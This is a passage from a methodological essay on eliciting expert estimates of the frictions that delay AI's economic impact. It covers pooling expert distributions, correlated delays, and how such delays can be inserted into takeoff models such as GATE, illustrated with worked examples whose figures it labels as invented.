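The effect of frictions could also be estimated by comparing the economists' forecasts with a takeoff model that leaves out most frictions. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports simulations with one such model, Epoch AI's GATE. In its standard version, world growth can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks. With three optional constraints on investment and job switching turned on, GATE still gives 12% growth when AI can do 40% of tasks, which is 8.5 percentage points more than the economists' 3.5%.

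The two figures describe quite different things:

| | GATE with all three brakes | Economists, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Place | World | United States |
| Period | When AI can do 40% of tasks | 2045–2049 |
| AI ability | 40% of tasks | Better than people at most tasks by 2030 |
| Investment in AI | Whatever a planner finds worthwhile | Whatever each economist expects |
| Time to adopt AI | Not modelled explicitly | Whatever each economist expects |

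Investment alone could explain a large part of the gap. In GATE's standard version, the world invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about 24% of world output. Two of the brakes reduce this to around 15%, still far more than actual spending. Potlogea and Ho say they do not fully understand the difference. They intended the model for broad insights rather than precise predictions, and consider its standard forecast of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely.

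The economists may also disagree with GATE about how an economy works. If AI can write contracts but not repair roofs, growth depends partly on how far cheap contracts can make up for expensive roof repairs. Potlogea and Ho found that this kind of bottleneck slowed growth less than they had expected. But the Forecasting Research Institute reports that a number of economists doubted that a developed country could sustain double-digit growth. An economist with that view would not forecast 12% growth even if every employer adopted AI overnight.

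Three invented economists show why the delay can't be recovered from a growth forecast. All of them expect rapid progress by 2030 and growth of 3.5% in 2045–2049:

| | Years until AI does half of US remote work | Why growth is 3.5% in 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|
| Economist H | 4 | Nursing and building still need people, which holds back the whole economy |
| Economist J | 10 | AI caused a boom in the early 2040s, but it is over |
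| Economist K | 25 | The boom has not started yet |

If the analyst attributed the whole gap between 3.5% and GATE's 12% to friction, all three would seem to expect the same amount of friction.

### The missing catch-up

If AI would raise growth to 12% a year, and the only obstacle is that firms need ten years to adopt it, then the 12% growth arrives ten years late. An economist who expects only a delay like this should therefore forecast a period of very fast growth at some point.

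The economists' median growth forecast under rapid progress barely rises, from 3.3% in 2025–2029 to 3.5% in 2045–2049. Suppose growth is 2.5% a year until firms have adopted AI and 12% afterwards. For growth to average 3.5% over 2045–2049, the delay would have to last more than 18 years and end around the middle of 2049, just months before the forecast period does. It seems more likely that most of the economists expect AI to have a smaller effect on growth, however long adoption takes.

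This is not conclusive, because the survey covered only two five-year periods. Karger and colleagues drew straight lines between them to project the size of the economy, so a boom from 2032 to 2042 would not show up in the results. An economist who is unsure when a boom will come could also give a low median for any five-year period and account for a possible boom in her 90% quantile. The median 90% quantile rose from 5.5% to 7%, which allows for some catch-up but not much.

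Other experts expect a larger increase. The AI experts' median rises from 3.7% to 5.3%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that in LEAP's survey of June and July 2026, the median expert predicted 5% growth in advanced economies in 2050 after rapid progress, with a one-in-ten chance of at least 10%. That growth could be catch-up after a long delay, or it could equally come from AI that kept improving after 2030.

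Three more questions about the rapid scenario would have distinguished economists H, J and K. The first is the year in which AI first does half of US remote work, which would be 2034 for H and 2055 for K. The second is average growth from 2030 to 2044, which would reveal J's boom. The third is average growth in the five years after AI first does half of that work, which would reveal K's boom.

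## Combining the answers into one distribution of delays

A takeoff model needs a single distribution of delays, but each expert on a panel gives their own, and often a separate one for each friction. The analyst has to average across the experts and work out how the frictions add up. Either step can double or triple the estimated chance of a very long delay.

### Averaging years or averaging probabilities

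Suppose an operations manager gives 1, 2 and 4 years as her 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for the remote-work delay, and a labour lawyer gives 3, 6 and 12. (The experts and estimates in this section's examples are invented.) The simplest way to combine them is to average each quantile, which gives 2, 4 and 8 years.

A linear pool averages probabilities instead. The manager sees a 95% chance that the delay will be under 4 years and the lawyer sees a 17% chance, so the pool's probability is 56%. The analyst repeats this for other lengths of time and finds the ones at which the average reaches 5%, 50% and 95%. This requires a full probability distribution for each expert. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the delay follows a bell curve, fits both sets of answers exactly.

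| | 5% quantile | 50% quantile | 95% quantile | Chance of more than 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | 1 | 2 | 4 | under 0.1% |
| Lawyer | 3 | 6 | 12 | 25% |
| Average of quantiles | 2 | 4 | 8 | 5% |
| Linear pool, equal weights | 1.2 | 3.5 | 10.3 | 12% |

The two rules also differ in the middle of the distribution. The manager gives a 15% chance of a delay between 3 and 5 years, and the lawyer gives 28%. The linear pool gives 22%, but the average of quantiles gives 45%, which is higher than either person's estimate.

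Lichtendahl and colleagues (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, show that both rules always produce the same mean (4.4 years here), but that averaging quantiles always produces a smaller variance. Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, give the formula for the pool:

variance of the linear pool = average of the experts' variances + variance of the experts' means

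In the example, the second term, which measures disagreement, makes up about half of the pool's variance. Averaging quantiles leaves out disagreement of this kind. If the lawyer added ten years to all her answers, the averaged distribution would move five years later but would not get wider.

A third rule, the logarithmic pool, multiplies the experts' distributions together instead of averaging them. It would give 1.7, 3.5 and 6.9 years. Williams and colleagues warn that if a single expert gives some value zero probability, this rule excludes it for the whole panel. So one manager who was sure the delay would be under ten years could rule out longer delays, even if everyone else thought them possible.

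### Which rule does better

Lichtendahl and colleagues tested the first two rules on forecasts of economic growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Averaging quantiles did better, both where the averaged probabilities were overconfident and where they were underconfident.

Linear pools also have a theoretical problem. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved in *Combining probability forecasts* that if several forecasters are well calibrated but give different probabilities, any weighted average of their probabilities is poorly calibrated. Good forecasters usually disagree because they know different things, and averaging their answers leaves the group less certain than their combined knowledge justifies.

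*Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) extends this result to full distributions, such as an expert's distribution of delays. It shows that linear pooling tends to increase the spread, which helps if the experts' ranges are too narrow but is a drawback if they are already about right. The paper also describes ways to reshape a pool that is too wide, but estimating the correction requires past forecasts and outcomes, and ten or twenty seed questions are probably too few.

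Experts' ranges are usually too narrow. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, compared the rules in 49 studies. The average of quantiles had a calibration score below 0.05 in 28 studies, while the equal-weight linear pool did in 2 and performance weights did in 3. Averaging quantiles was about twice as informative as the equal-weight pool, but much of that precision was false. There were exceptions, including a study of food prices after Brexit, in which averaging quantiles did best.

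These results conflict less than they seem to. Professional economic forecasters study the same statistics, repeatedly forecast the same quantities, and soon learn how accurate they were. Much of their disagreement may therefore be noise. A friction panel looks more like Cooke's studies, where specialists from different fields answered unfamiliar questions, so the linear pool is the better default for delays.

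When nobody can check the answers in time, Howerton and colleagues suggest averaging quantiles if each expert is making a slightly noisy estimate of the same thing, and averaging probabilities if the experts describe different possible futures. Averaging probabilities keeps those futures separate in the combined distribution.

They illustrated this with four simulated models of an epidemic, two of which assumed that immunity wears off and two that it lasts. For the total number of cases, averaging quantiles produced a peak between the two outcomes that the models predicted, and the linear pool scored better in 84% of simulated outcomes. Immunity mattered little for the size of the largest wave, where the models differed mainly in their estimates of how fast the disease spread. For that quantity, averaging quantiles scored better in 54% of outcomes, and in 71% when the true rate of spread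 was the average of the models' rates.

Two grid engineers who read the same records and estimate waits of 40 and 46 months probably differ because of noise. A manager and a lawyer may differ because only one of them expects Congress to reserve certain jobs for people. In that case, the analyst should publish their separate distributions alongside the combined one, so that readers can drop one if Congress settles the question. A takeoff model with many other uncertain inputs still needs a single distribution, because running every combination of experts and inputs would soon become unmanageable.

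### Carrying "never" through the calculation

Averaging quantiles fails once an expert gives "never" more than a 5% chance, because she then has no overall 95% quantile to average. Substituting a very large number makes things worse, because it can dominate the average. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reports that when AI researchers estimated how many years it would take for full automation of labour to have a 50% chance of being feasible, their median answer was 70 years, but a few enormous answers raised the mean to 784,000.

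A linear pool can include "never" without inventing a date for it. For each expert, the analyst calculates:

probability that the change has happened by year t = P(already) + [1 − P(already) − P(never)] × P(delay under t years, if neither applies)

The resulting curve levels off below 100%, and the remaining gap is the probability of "never". The analyst then averages these curves, gap included.

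Taking the median of the experts' medians hides disagreement about whether the change will happen at all. Suppose five experts all give 3, 6 and 12 years as their quantiles if the change happens within 50 years. Three are certain that it will, while the other two put "never" at 45%. The overall median is 6 years for each of the three and about 10.5 for each of the two doubters, so the median of medians is 6. A reader would conclude that the doubters made no difference. In the linear pool, the median is only slightly higher, at 6.8 years, but the probability of "never" is 18%, and the chance of waiting more than 12 years is 22%, compared with 5% if all five were certain.

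Taking the median probability at every date has the same effect, because three experts who agree determine the median whatever the other two say. Adamczewski found this pattern in the survey of AI researchers. Most thought full automation of labour was almost certain to be feasible by 2500, but a minority did not, so the mean probability was far below the median. He still uses the median in his preferred analysis, mainly because it gives the same result whether he aggregates dates or probabilities, but he has very low confidence that this is an improvement. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* shows that medians are better calibrated than means when the experts are independent and well calibrated, but a friction panel is unlikely to meet either condition.

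Pooling the durations with equal weights and then subtracting the average probability of "never" is also a mistake. If the manager puts "never" at zero and the lawyer puts it at 50%, the manager accounts for two thirds of the probability that the change happens at all, so her durations should have twice the weight of the lawyer's. Averaging the complete curves applies these weights automatically.

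Cunen, Roksvåg and colleagues (2025) faced a related problem in *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology*, where they combined forecasts of the first hard freeze of the season in Norway and nearby areas. One set of forecasts ended on 15 November, and in some of its simulations the temperature had not yet dropped below zero. They treated those cases as censored, meaning the freeze comes at some unknown later date. This makes sense for a Norwegian winter, but for remote work it would turn "not within 50 years" into "eventually", so the analyst should keep "never" as a separate outcome.

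### Delays in sequence and in parallel

If firms can adopt AI only after new data centres open, the total delay is the construction time plus the adoption time. If firms can prepare during construction, the total is the longer of the two.

Suppose the panel's 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles are 1, 3 and 7 years for buildout and 1, 2 and 6 years for adoption. To simplify the arithmetic, the analyst can replace each distribution with these three values and weight them 30%, 40% and 30%. The outer values get 30% each because each represents a range of short or long delays.

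The total also depends on whether the two delays tend to be long in the same scenarios. The chance that buildout takes 7 years and adoption takes 6 is 9% (30% × 30%) if the delays are independent, and 30% if those two long delays always occur together.

| | Average total | Shortest total | Longest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In sequence, independent | 6.5 years | 2 years (9%) | 13 years (9%) |
| In sequence, moving together | 6.5 years | 2 years (30%) | 13 years (30%) |
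| In parallel, independent | 4.5 years | 1 year (9%) | 7 years (30%) |
| In parallel, moving together | 3.6 years | 1 year (30%) | 7 years (30%) |

When two delays tend to be long or short together, and one follows the other, their average total is the same as if they were independent, but very short and very long totals are more likely. If the delays run in parallel, the average is lower than under independence, because only the longer delay counts and long delays tend to fall in the same scenarios.

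Most real delays partly overlap. An insurer may be able to do everything except the final testing before its computing capacity is ready. If buildout takes 7 years and adoption takes 6, but the last 2 years of adoption have to come after buildout, the total is 9 years, rather than 13 (no overlap) or 7 (full overlap). Before adding up the delays, the analyst should therefore ask the experts which steps can start early.

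When the question concerns the whole economy, the analyst also has to combine industries, by finding when AI would do a given share of the work, such as half, rather than by adding the delays or taking the longest. Suppose customer service makes up 30% of remote work and has a total delay of 3 years, accounting makes up 30% and takes 5 years, and law and medicine together make up 40% and take 15 years. AI passes half of the work after 5 years, when it is doing both customer service and accounting. A further ten-year delay in law and medicine would not change that date.

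### Estimating how far delays move together

People often add up the 90% quantiles of several delays and call the result the 90% quantile of the total. Cooke's analysis of quantile averages implies that this is correct if the delays move together perfectly, so that whenever one is at its 90% quantile, the others are too. Otherwise, the sum will usually overstate the chance of a very long total delay, while treating the delays as independent will usually understate it.

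An analyst can find out whether an expert thinks two delays are linked by asking for conditional quantiles: "Suppose buildout turns out to take seven years. What are your quantiles for adoption now?" If the expert repeats her earlier answers of 1, 2 and 6 years, she considers the delays independent. If her median rises from 2 to 4 years, she sees a link, and the analyst should ask what it is.

When delays from different frictions are correlated, the reason is often a shared cause. Anton Leicht points out in *The AI Takeoff Political Economy* that the growth of US nuclear power stalled after the Three Mile Island accident, and that a dockworkers' union blocked port automation despite its economic advantages. He also expects support for AI to depend on which party holds power. A serious AI accident would frighten legislators and customers and could hold up permits for data centres, so it could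 lengthen all three classes of friction at once.

The analyst can put such a cause into the calculation directly. Suppose the panel sees a 25% chance of a serious accident. After an accident, buildout and adoption each have a 75% chance of being long, and without one they each have a 15% chance. Each delay still has a 30% chance of being long overall. But the chance that both are long is now:

25% × 75% × 75% + 75% × 15% × 15% = about 16%

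This is nearly twice the 9% for independent delays. Naming the cause also makes the estimate easy to update, because anyone can replace the 25% if an accident happens.

When there are many small shared causes, a copula is more practical. This is a function that joins separate distributions into a joint one without changing any of them. For a normal copula, the analyst needs a correlation, which can come from one simple question: "If buildout takes longer than your median, how likely is adoption to take longer than your median too?" An answer of 50% means that the delays are independent, and 100% means that they move together perfectly. The conversion is:

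correlation = sin(π × (answer − 0.5))

An answer of 70% gives a correlation of 0.59. The computer then repeats three steps thousands of times:

1. Draw two numbers from bell curves with that correlation.
2. Convert each number to a percentile.
3. Read off the buildout time at the first percentile and the adoption time at the second.

In the three-value example, this makes the chance of the 13-year case about 17%. Normal copulas may understate how often the most extreme delays coincide in a crisis, so another kind is worth trying to see whether the result changes much. The number of pairs to ask about also grows quickly, from three with three delays to 45 with ten, so the analyst should ask only about the pairs that could change the total most.

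It is better to add up each expert's delays and then pool the totals than to pool the answers for each friction and then add independent draws. Suppose the manager expects 2 years for buildout and 2 for adoption, while the lawyer expects 6 for each. Pooling their totals gives equal chances of 4 and 12 years. If the analyst pools each friction first, half of the simulated totals will be 8 years, which neither expert believes. Pooling totals works only if every expert has answered for every friction. If the engineers answered only about buildout and the managers only about adoption, the analyst has to pool each friction separately and choose a correlation between the two results.

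### When faster AI means more friction

The speed of AI progress may itself be a shared cause of delays. Leicht's *Homeostatic AI Progress* argues that frictions grow as AI develops and spreads faster, and that they then slow it down again. He gives three reasons:

- **Organisational strain.** An AI company whose customers multiply within two years has to hire for marketing, reliability and legal work, and its managers have less time for research. Leicht considers this the weakest of the three effects.
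- **Competition for chips.** The supply of chips in a given year depends on decisions made years earlier. If AI suddenly becomes much more useful, running it takes chips away from developing better systems.
- **Backlash.** People have less time to find new work, and governments less time to help them. Leicht contrasts the sudden automation of weaving, which led to violent uprisings, with the slower automation of farming.

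The argument is plausible, but Leicht does not estimate the size of any of these effects, and weaving and farming differed in more than speed. He also accepts that AI could weaken the effect by speeding up research, improving chip production or helping institutions manage the change.

An expert's estimates may not rise or fall steadily with the speed of AI progress, because better systems also increase the benefit of adopting early. For example, she might give a median delay of 12 years if AI goes from doing 80% of remote work to doing all of it in one year, 10 years if this takes three years, and 14 years if it takes ten, because she expects sudden layoffs to provoke restrictive laws in the fastest case and employers to wait for better systems in the slowest.

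If speed affects friction strongly, drawing the arrival date and the delay independently can badly distort the forecast. Suppose AI that can do most remote work is equally likely to arrive in 3 years or in 10. An expert who agrees with Leicht expects a further delay of 12 years after the early arrival and 6 after the late one, so they expect AI to do half of the work either 15 or 16 years from now. Independent draws would also produce totals of 9 and 22 years, each with a 25% chance, though the expert considers both impossible.

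The analyst should let the takeoff model produce a speed first and then draw a delay that fits that speed. Asking about the steps that lead to a backlash would also help, such as how likely Congress is to restrict AI if a tenth of office workers lose their jobs within a year. An expert on legislation can judge that more easily than the effect of "fast AI progress" on the total delay. Strain inside AI companies and competition for chips would slow the development of AI as well as its use. A delay added after AI becomes capable cannot represent slower development, so both need separate questions.

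## Putting elicited delays into a takeoff model

Once the panel's answers form a single distribution of delays, the analyst has to combine it with a forecast of AI capability. The simplest way is to add the delays to the dates a takeoff model produces. The analyst can also use the experts' answers to set parameters inside the model, or run the model thousands of times and give more weight to the runs that agree with the experts' forecasts. The same answers can lead to quite different results depending on the method.

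### How sea-level researchers filled a gap

Climate researchers have already used expert judgment to supply a missing part of a model. Physical models predict fairly well how much the oceans will expand as they warm, but are much less reliable about how quickly the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets will lose ice. For *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019), Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues asked 22 specialists to estimate this ice loss.

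The experts gave quantiles for three processes in each of three ice sheets: snowfall that adds ice, melting at the surface, and the flow of ice into the sea. They did this for several dates up to 2300 and for two levels of warming. The researchers weighted the answers with Cooke's classical model and also asked how strongly the processes would move together. For 2100, the combined estimates of how much the ice sheets will raise sea level were:

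| Warming by 2100 | Median | 95% quantile |
|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 26 cm | 81 cm |
| 5°C | 51 cm | 178 cm |

Allowing for links between the processes raised the estimates by roughly 15%. Bamber and colleagues then added projections for warming oceans and mountain glaciers. In the hotter scenario, the 95th percentile for total sea-level rise was more than two metres.

In its 2021 report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change kept this kind of evidence separate from its main range for sea-level rise. That range was 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100 under very high emissions, and the panel added, with low confidence, that it could not rule out a rise approaching two metres. A friction study could similarly publish the takeoff model's dates both with and without the elicited delays.

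But sea level is an easier case. Melting ice does little to change how much the oceans expand this century, so the researchers could estimate the two separately and add them. Frictions can slow the development of AI itself, and in that case adding separate estimates gives the wrong answer.

### Shifting the model's dates

If the delay comes entirely after the capability, the analyst can treat it like the ice sheets:

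1. Run the takeoff model many times with randomly drawn inputs, and record the date of the starting event in each run.
2. For each run, draw a delay that fits that run's date and speed of progress.
3. Add the delay to the date, or record "never".

This keeps the two forecasts separate, which is useful because capability forecasts change so much. The AI Futures Project notes that Davidson's model originally predicted artificial general intelligence in 2040, but gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data on computing power and algorithms. An analyst could update the capability dates and keep the panel's delays, as long as the experts had said how their answers depend on the starting year.

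The takeoff model must give a date for the same event from which the experts measured the delay. The AI Futures Model does not give a date for AI that can do 80% of remote work. It does give one for a nearby milestone, AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but that is a much higher standard, so adding the panel's delay to that date would give a result that is too late. The AI Futures Project also describes the model's step from research skills to general abilities as very rough.

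An analyst who adds missing delays should also look for missing accelerations. In December 2025, Lifland raised the model's probability that superintelligence would arrive within three years of the Automated Coder from 43% to 60%, partly because the model omits AI's help with designing and producing hardware and with automating the wider economy. He thought these might make a substantial difference even within a year. If a panel's estimates of construction times already assume AI's help, the analyst should not shorten them again.

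### One delay at the end or one in every cycle

Suppose AI has to go through ten cycles of improvement before it can do most remote work. In each cycle, a company trains a system, customers pay to use it, and the company spends the money on chips for the next system. If each cycle takes a year, the whole process takes ten years.

An expert who says "adoption takes six months" could mean a single delay at the end or a delay in every cycle. If customers take six months to adopt the final system but adopted all the earlier ones immediately, the total is 10.5 years. If they take an extra six months in every cycle, and the company can't buy more chips until they pay, the total is 15 years.

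The difference is even more important if AI speeds up its own development. The last column of this table assumes that each cycle is 20% shorter than the one before:

| | Every cycle takes a year | Cycles get shorter |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 10 years | 4.5 years |
| Six months at the end | 10.5 years | 5 years |
| Six months in every cycle | 15 years | 9.5 years |

In the accelerating case, the tenth cycle takes about seven weeks, so a six-month wait is nearly four times as long as the work it interrupts. A friction that adds little time to a slow takeoff can therefore determine how long a fast one takes.

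Real companies don't always have to wait for revenue from customers, because investors may pay for the next system in advance. To estimate how much of the delay recurs, the analyst could ask experts how many months after release a new system usually earns back its training cost, and what share of the next system's budget comes from customers.

Investors may also react to a delay before it happens. If they expect companies to take ten years to adopt AI, its profits are worth less to them today. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a profit that arrives ten years late is worth about 61% as much. Potlogea and Ho suggest expected regulatory barriers as one possible reason why actual AI investment is so far below the level that is optimal in GATE. Adding ten years to GATE's dates would leave out this effect, because investment in the model would still be based on profits arriving soon.

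### Replacing parameters inside the model

A delay that recurs in every cycle has to go into the model's equations. The three takeoff models have some parameters for buildout, but hardly any for adoption or regulation:

| Friction | Davidson | *GATE* | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical buildout | Growth of spending on training and of computation per dollar | Adjustment timescales for computing hardware (2 years) and other capital (1 year) | Growth of computing power |
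| Slow adoption | None, though the definition of "readily" allows up to a year | None for employers, but a switch that stops workers from changing tasks | None outside the AI company |
| Regulation | None | None for occupations, but users can cap training runs or tax hardware | None, as the forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown |

Even where a parameter exists, it may not be a delay. GATE's adjustment timescale for computing hardware is measured in years, so an analyst might be tempted to enter the number of years that experts think a chip plant takes to build. But the parameter controls how quickly costs rise when the world adds hardware faster. Simplifying the equation in *GATE* gives:

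cost multiplier = [(1 + timescale × growth)^exponent − 1] ÷ (exponent × timescale × growth)

Growth here is the computing power added in a year as a fraction of what already exists. With the default timescale of two years and exponent of four, adding 50% in a year costs 3.75 times as much as it would without this friction, and adding 100% costs ten times as much. If the timescale is four years, adding 100% costs 39 times as much.

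GATE therefore lets a rich enough buyer expand as fast as it likes. In reality, an extra billion dollars may not get a transformer delivered next month. Experts also cannot easily judge an "adjustment timescale", so it is better to ask them about prices and quantities. For example, how much computing power could the world add next year if buyers paid 3.75 times the usual price on average? An answer of half of what already exists implies a timescale of two years, and a quarter implies four.

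The published explanation of a parameter can also be misleading. For ordinary capital such as buildings and machines, Epoch AI's documentation says that with a timescale of one year, investing 100% of the existing stock in a year means losing around 70% of the investment to adjustment costs, but the formula beside it gives a loss of only about 27%. An expert who expected a 70% loss would need a timescale of nearly 16 years, far outside the suggested range of six months to two years. An analyst should work through at least one example by hand before asking experts to choose a value.

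Where a model has no parameter for a friction, the modeller has to add one. In GATE, AI systems can start doing a task as soon as developers have used enough computing power to train them for it. A modeller could also require a set number of years to pass after AI becomes capable of the task. This delay could be zero for writing advertising copy and twelve years for writing prescriptions. GATE's imaginary planner looks decades ahead when deciding what to invest, so it would then also invest less in AI that could not be used for a long time.

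Adding an elicited delay to a takeoff model takes more work than shifting a date, and the modeller has to check that the modified model still behaves sensibly. GATE, for instance, calculates in one-year steps, so a six-month delay would require shorter steps and matching changes to other parameters.

### Reweighting the model's runs

The analyst can also leave the equations alone. Most takeoff models can run thousands of times with different inputs, and some runs will look more like what experts expect than others. The analyst chooses something observable that both the model and the experts can forecast, then gives each run a weight:

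weight of a run = experts' probability for its group ÷ share of runs in that group

Suppose a takeoff model has run 1,000 times, and a panel has forecast how much data-centre capacity the United States will have in 2029. The numbers are invented:

| Capacity in 2029 | Share of runs | Experts' probability | Weight of each run | Average takeoff length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60 gigawatts | 10% | 40% | 4 | 8 years |
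| 60 to 120 gigawatts | 30% | 45% | 1.5 | 5 years |
| Over 120 gigawatts | 60% | 15% | 0.25 | 3 years |

The average takeoff lasts 4.1 years in the unweighted runs and 5.9 years after reweighting. The experts only had to forecast a quantity that a grid engineer might know well, not takeoff itself, and by 2030 anyone can check the answer.

Reweighting can't create outcomes that the model never produces. If the experts had given a 30% probability to less than 40 gigawatts, and no run had come out that low, there would be no runs to weight more heavily. Even a milder mismatch makes the result depend on few runs. In the example, the 1,000 weighted runs provide about as much information as 430 unweighted ones. If the equivalent number of unweighted runs fell to 20, the analyst would have to change the model.

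More seriously, reweighting can produce the right forecast for the wrong reason. Suppose an analyst reweighted GATE's runs to match the economists' median forecast of 3.5% growth after rapid AI progress. GATE has no parameter for slow adoption by employers, so the runs with low growth would mostly be ones where AI automates fewer tasks. The reweighted model would then predict weak AI, although the economists were asked to assume strong AI.

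To reduce this risk, the analyst can match two quantities at once, such as growth and the share of tasks AI can do. If hardly any runs match both, the model probably lacks a friction the experts have in mind.

### What GATE's own frictions change

GATE includes three optional components that make its forecasts less extreme:

- **Research externalities.** A company that develops a better chip captures only part of the benefit, because others learn from its work. The planner therefore sees only a fraction of the effect of research spending, by default an eighth, and spends less.
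- **Investor uncertainty.** The planner no longer knows whether AI will ever be able to do every task, and finds out only as AI improves.
- **Labour reallocation frictions.** People whose tasks AI takes over never move to other tasks.

Potlogea and Ho used a tenth instead of an eighth for research, and assumed investors saw a 50% chance that automation would stop at 30% of tasks. Research externalities alone barely changed AI investment in the first year. Adding investor uncertainty caused nearly all of the drop in that investment to around 15% of world output. With labour frictions added too, growth still passed 30% a year around the point where AI could do everything.

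A short calculation with GATE's default settings shows how much depends on whether people can change tasks. Suppose AI does 40% of tasks and there is no limit on the number of AI workers. The remaining 60% of tasks then hold back the economy, and total labour input compared with an economy without AI is:

if people move to the remaining tasks: 0.6^(−2.54) = 3.7 times

if they stay where they are: 0.6^(−1.54) = 2.2 times

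The true figure should lie between these two, since only some claims handlers will retrain as nurses. An expert panel could estimate how many people change occupation within five years of losing a job to software, but GATE can currently model only everyone changing or no one changing.

Two of these three components reduce investment, and the third concerns what workers do after employers have adopted AI. None of Potlogea and Ho's runs includes delays before adoption, such as a hospital waiting for a regulator or an insurer spending two years cleaning up its records, so the three components don't amount to a version of GATE with friction.

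Potlogea and Ho worry that if they keep adding bottlenecks to make the model's growth less extreme, they may be forcing it to give the answer they want. An analyst who adjusts the delays until growth looks reasonable only reproduces his own view of what is reasonable, so it is better to elicit the delays before running the model and publish them whatever the result.

### Disputed defaults

GATE's starting point is a problem for anyone who wants to add frictions. In the standard version, AI investment in 2025 is more than a hundred times the roughly $200 billion that *GATE* gives for actual yearly spending on computing hardware. The announcement of *GATE* itself calls such an allocation unrealistic. Adding a panel's buildout delays to this version would slow a construction boom that never happened. It would be better to hold investment close to its actual level for past years before adding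 the delays.

Two outside reviews criticise GATE for different reasons. In one, which took him about three hours, Greenblatt found that even the model's fast preset, based on 95th-percentile values, was much less aggressive than the takeoff he considers most likely. He objects that the model in effect ignores AI that works faster or better than people, including the possibility that such AI would speed up the construction of chip factories. If he is right, a fixed adjustment timescale of two years is too long for the later stages of a takeoff, even if it matches past construction records.

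The other review, which Epoch AI also published, is more favourable, but the reviewer calls the assumptions about adjustment costs controversial. The reviewer also criticises GATE for assuming that AI and human labour always complement each other to the same degree, when an AI system that assists a lawyer this year may replace or supervise her later. The reviewer recommends adding taxes and subsidies on investment, which could have large effects on timelines and could represent some government policies. The reviewer also questions whether companies underinvest in AI research, since firms competing for a near-monopoly may spend too much. In that case, the component for research externalities would shift GATE's results in the wrong direction.

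Epoch AI says GATE's outputs are conditional forecasts, not its own view of the future. A friction study can still use the model to compare how much a delay matters in different places, but it shouldn't report GATE's growth rates to the nearest percentage point.

### Delays the model already contains

Modellers often set parameters from historical data, which already include the frictions of the period. The two-year adjustment timescale in *GATE*, for example, comes from records of 635 chip-plant projects between 1990 and 2020, which took 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production, depending on the region. If a panel estimates that chip plants take two years to build and the analyst adds those two years to GATE's dates, the forecast counts the construction time twice.

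The records begin with construction, so they leave out any months a company spent waiting for a permit to build. To see which delays overlap, the analyst can compare the start and end of each elicited interval with those of the interval in the data.

Overlaps are harder to find when a model extrapolates a trend. For example, the coding trend behind the AI Futures Model already reflects any chip shortages and slow hiring that held back progress in the years it covers. An expert's estimate of future chip shortages belongs in the model only if those shortages will be worse than past ones, or if they aren't already covered by the model's separate assumption that growth in computing power will slow.

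Running the model on past years can reveal double counting. Suppose a model correctly reproduces a hundredfold increase in computing power over five past years, but gives only a sixtyfold increase once the analyst adds the panel's buildout delay. Since the model was accurate without the delay, its parameters must already have included at least part of it. If the panel expects a longer delay from some future year, the analyst should replace the old value with the new one from that year on, rather than add the two together.

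### The running example from start to finish

The panel's remote-work question assumed that AI would become able to do 80% of the work in 2030. A forecast has to replace that assumption with the range of dates from a takeoff model. All the numbers below are invented, and three values stand in for each full distribution:

| | Early or short (30%) | Middle (40%) | Late or long (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
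| Year AI can do 80% of remote work | 2029 | 2031 | 2036 |
| Wait for legal permission | 2 years | 4 years | 12 years |
| Wait for enough computing power | 1 year | 3 years | 6 years |
| Adoption after both waits | 2 years | 4 years | 8 years |

The panel thinks that governments will be less prepared if AI arrives early. The wait for permission is therefore one and a half times as long if AI arrives in 2029, and half as long if it arrives in 2036. Lawmakers and builders can work at the same time, but most employers will not reorganise until they have both permission and computing power. So for each draw:

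date = year AI is capable + the longer of the two waits + adoption time

For example, if AI is capable in 2029, the middle wait for permission is six years and the middle wait for computing power is three. These waits overlap, so with four more years for adoption, AI does half of the remote work in 2039. There are only 81 such combinations, so we can calculate them all. A real study would draw thousands of samples from the full distributions.

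| | 10% quantile | Median | 90% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do 80% of remote work | 2029 | 2031 | 2036 |
| AI does half of remote work | 2037 | 2043 | 2050 |

The median date moves back by 12 years, and the range between the 10% and 90% quantiles widens from 7 years to 13. These figures assume that AI eventually does half of the work. If the panel gives a 10% chance that it never does, the median stays at 2043, but the probability that AI does half of the work by 2050 falls from 90% to 81%.

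Adding up the median delays would have given 2039, which is four years too early, because long delays are much further above the median than short ones are below it, and adoption has to wait for whichever delay is longer.

### Which delay deserves more questions

To find out which input matters most, the analyst can fix one at its lowest value, let the others vary as before, and record the median date. Repeating this with the highest value shows how far that input can move the forecast.

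| Input held fixed | Median date, lowest value | Median date, highest value | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal permission | 2040 | 2049 | 9 years |
| Adoption | 2039 | 2045 | 6 years |
| Year AI is capable | 2040 | 2045 | 5 years |
| Computing power | 2041 | 2045 | 4 years |

In this example, the next round of questions should be about legal permission, because it matters more than the capability date, on which takeoff modellers spend most of their time. Varying the capability date across its seven-year range moves the median by only five years, because the wait for permission is longer when the capability arrives early.

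The same method can test how much an assumption affects the results. If the analyst drops the link between early arrival and slow permission, all three quantiles for half of remote work stay the same to the nearest year. Asking this panel more about the link would therefore be a poor use of their time, although such a link can matter a great deal in principle.

Varying one input at a time can miss interactions. When the delay for permission is set to its longest value, the wait for computing power has no effect, because the data centres are always ready by the time the law changes. But if Congress passed a law that opened most occupations to AI at once, that wait would affect the result. The analyst should therefore also vary the most important inputs in pairs.

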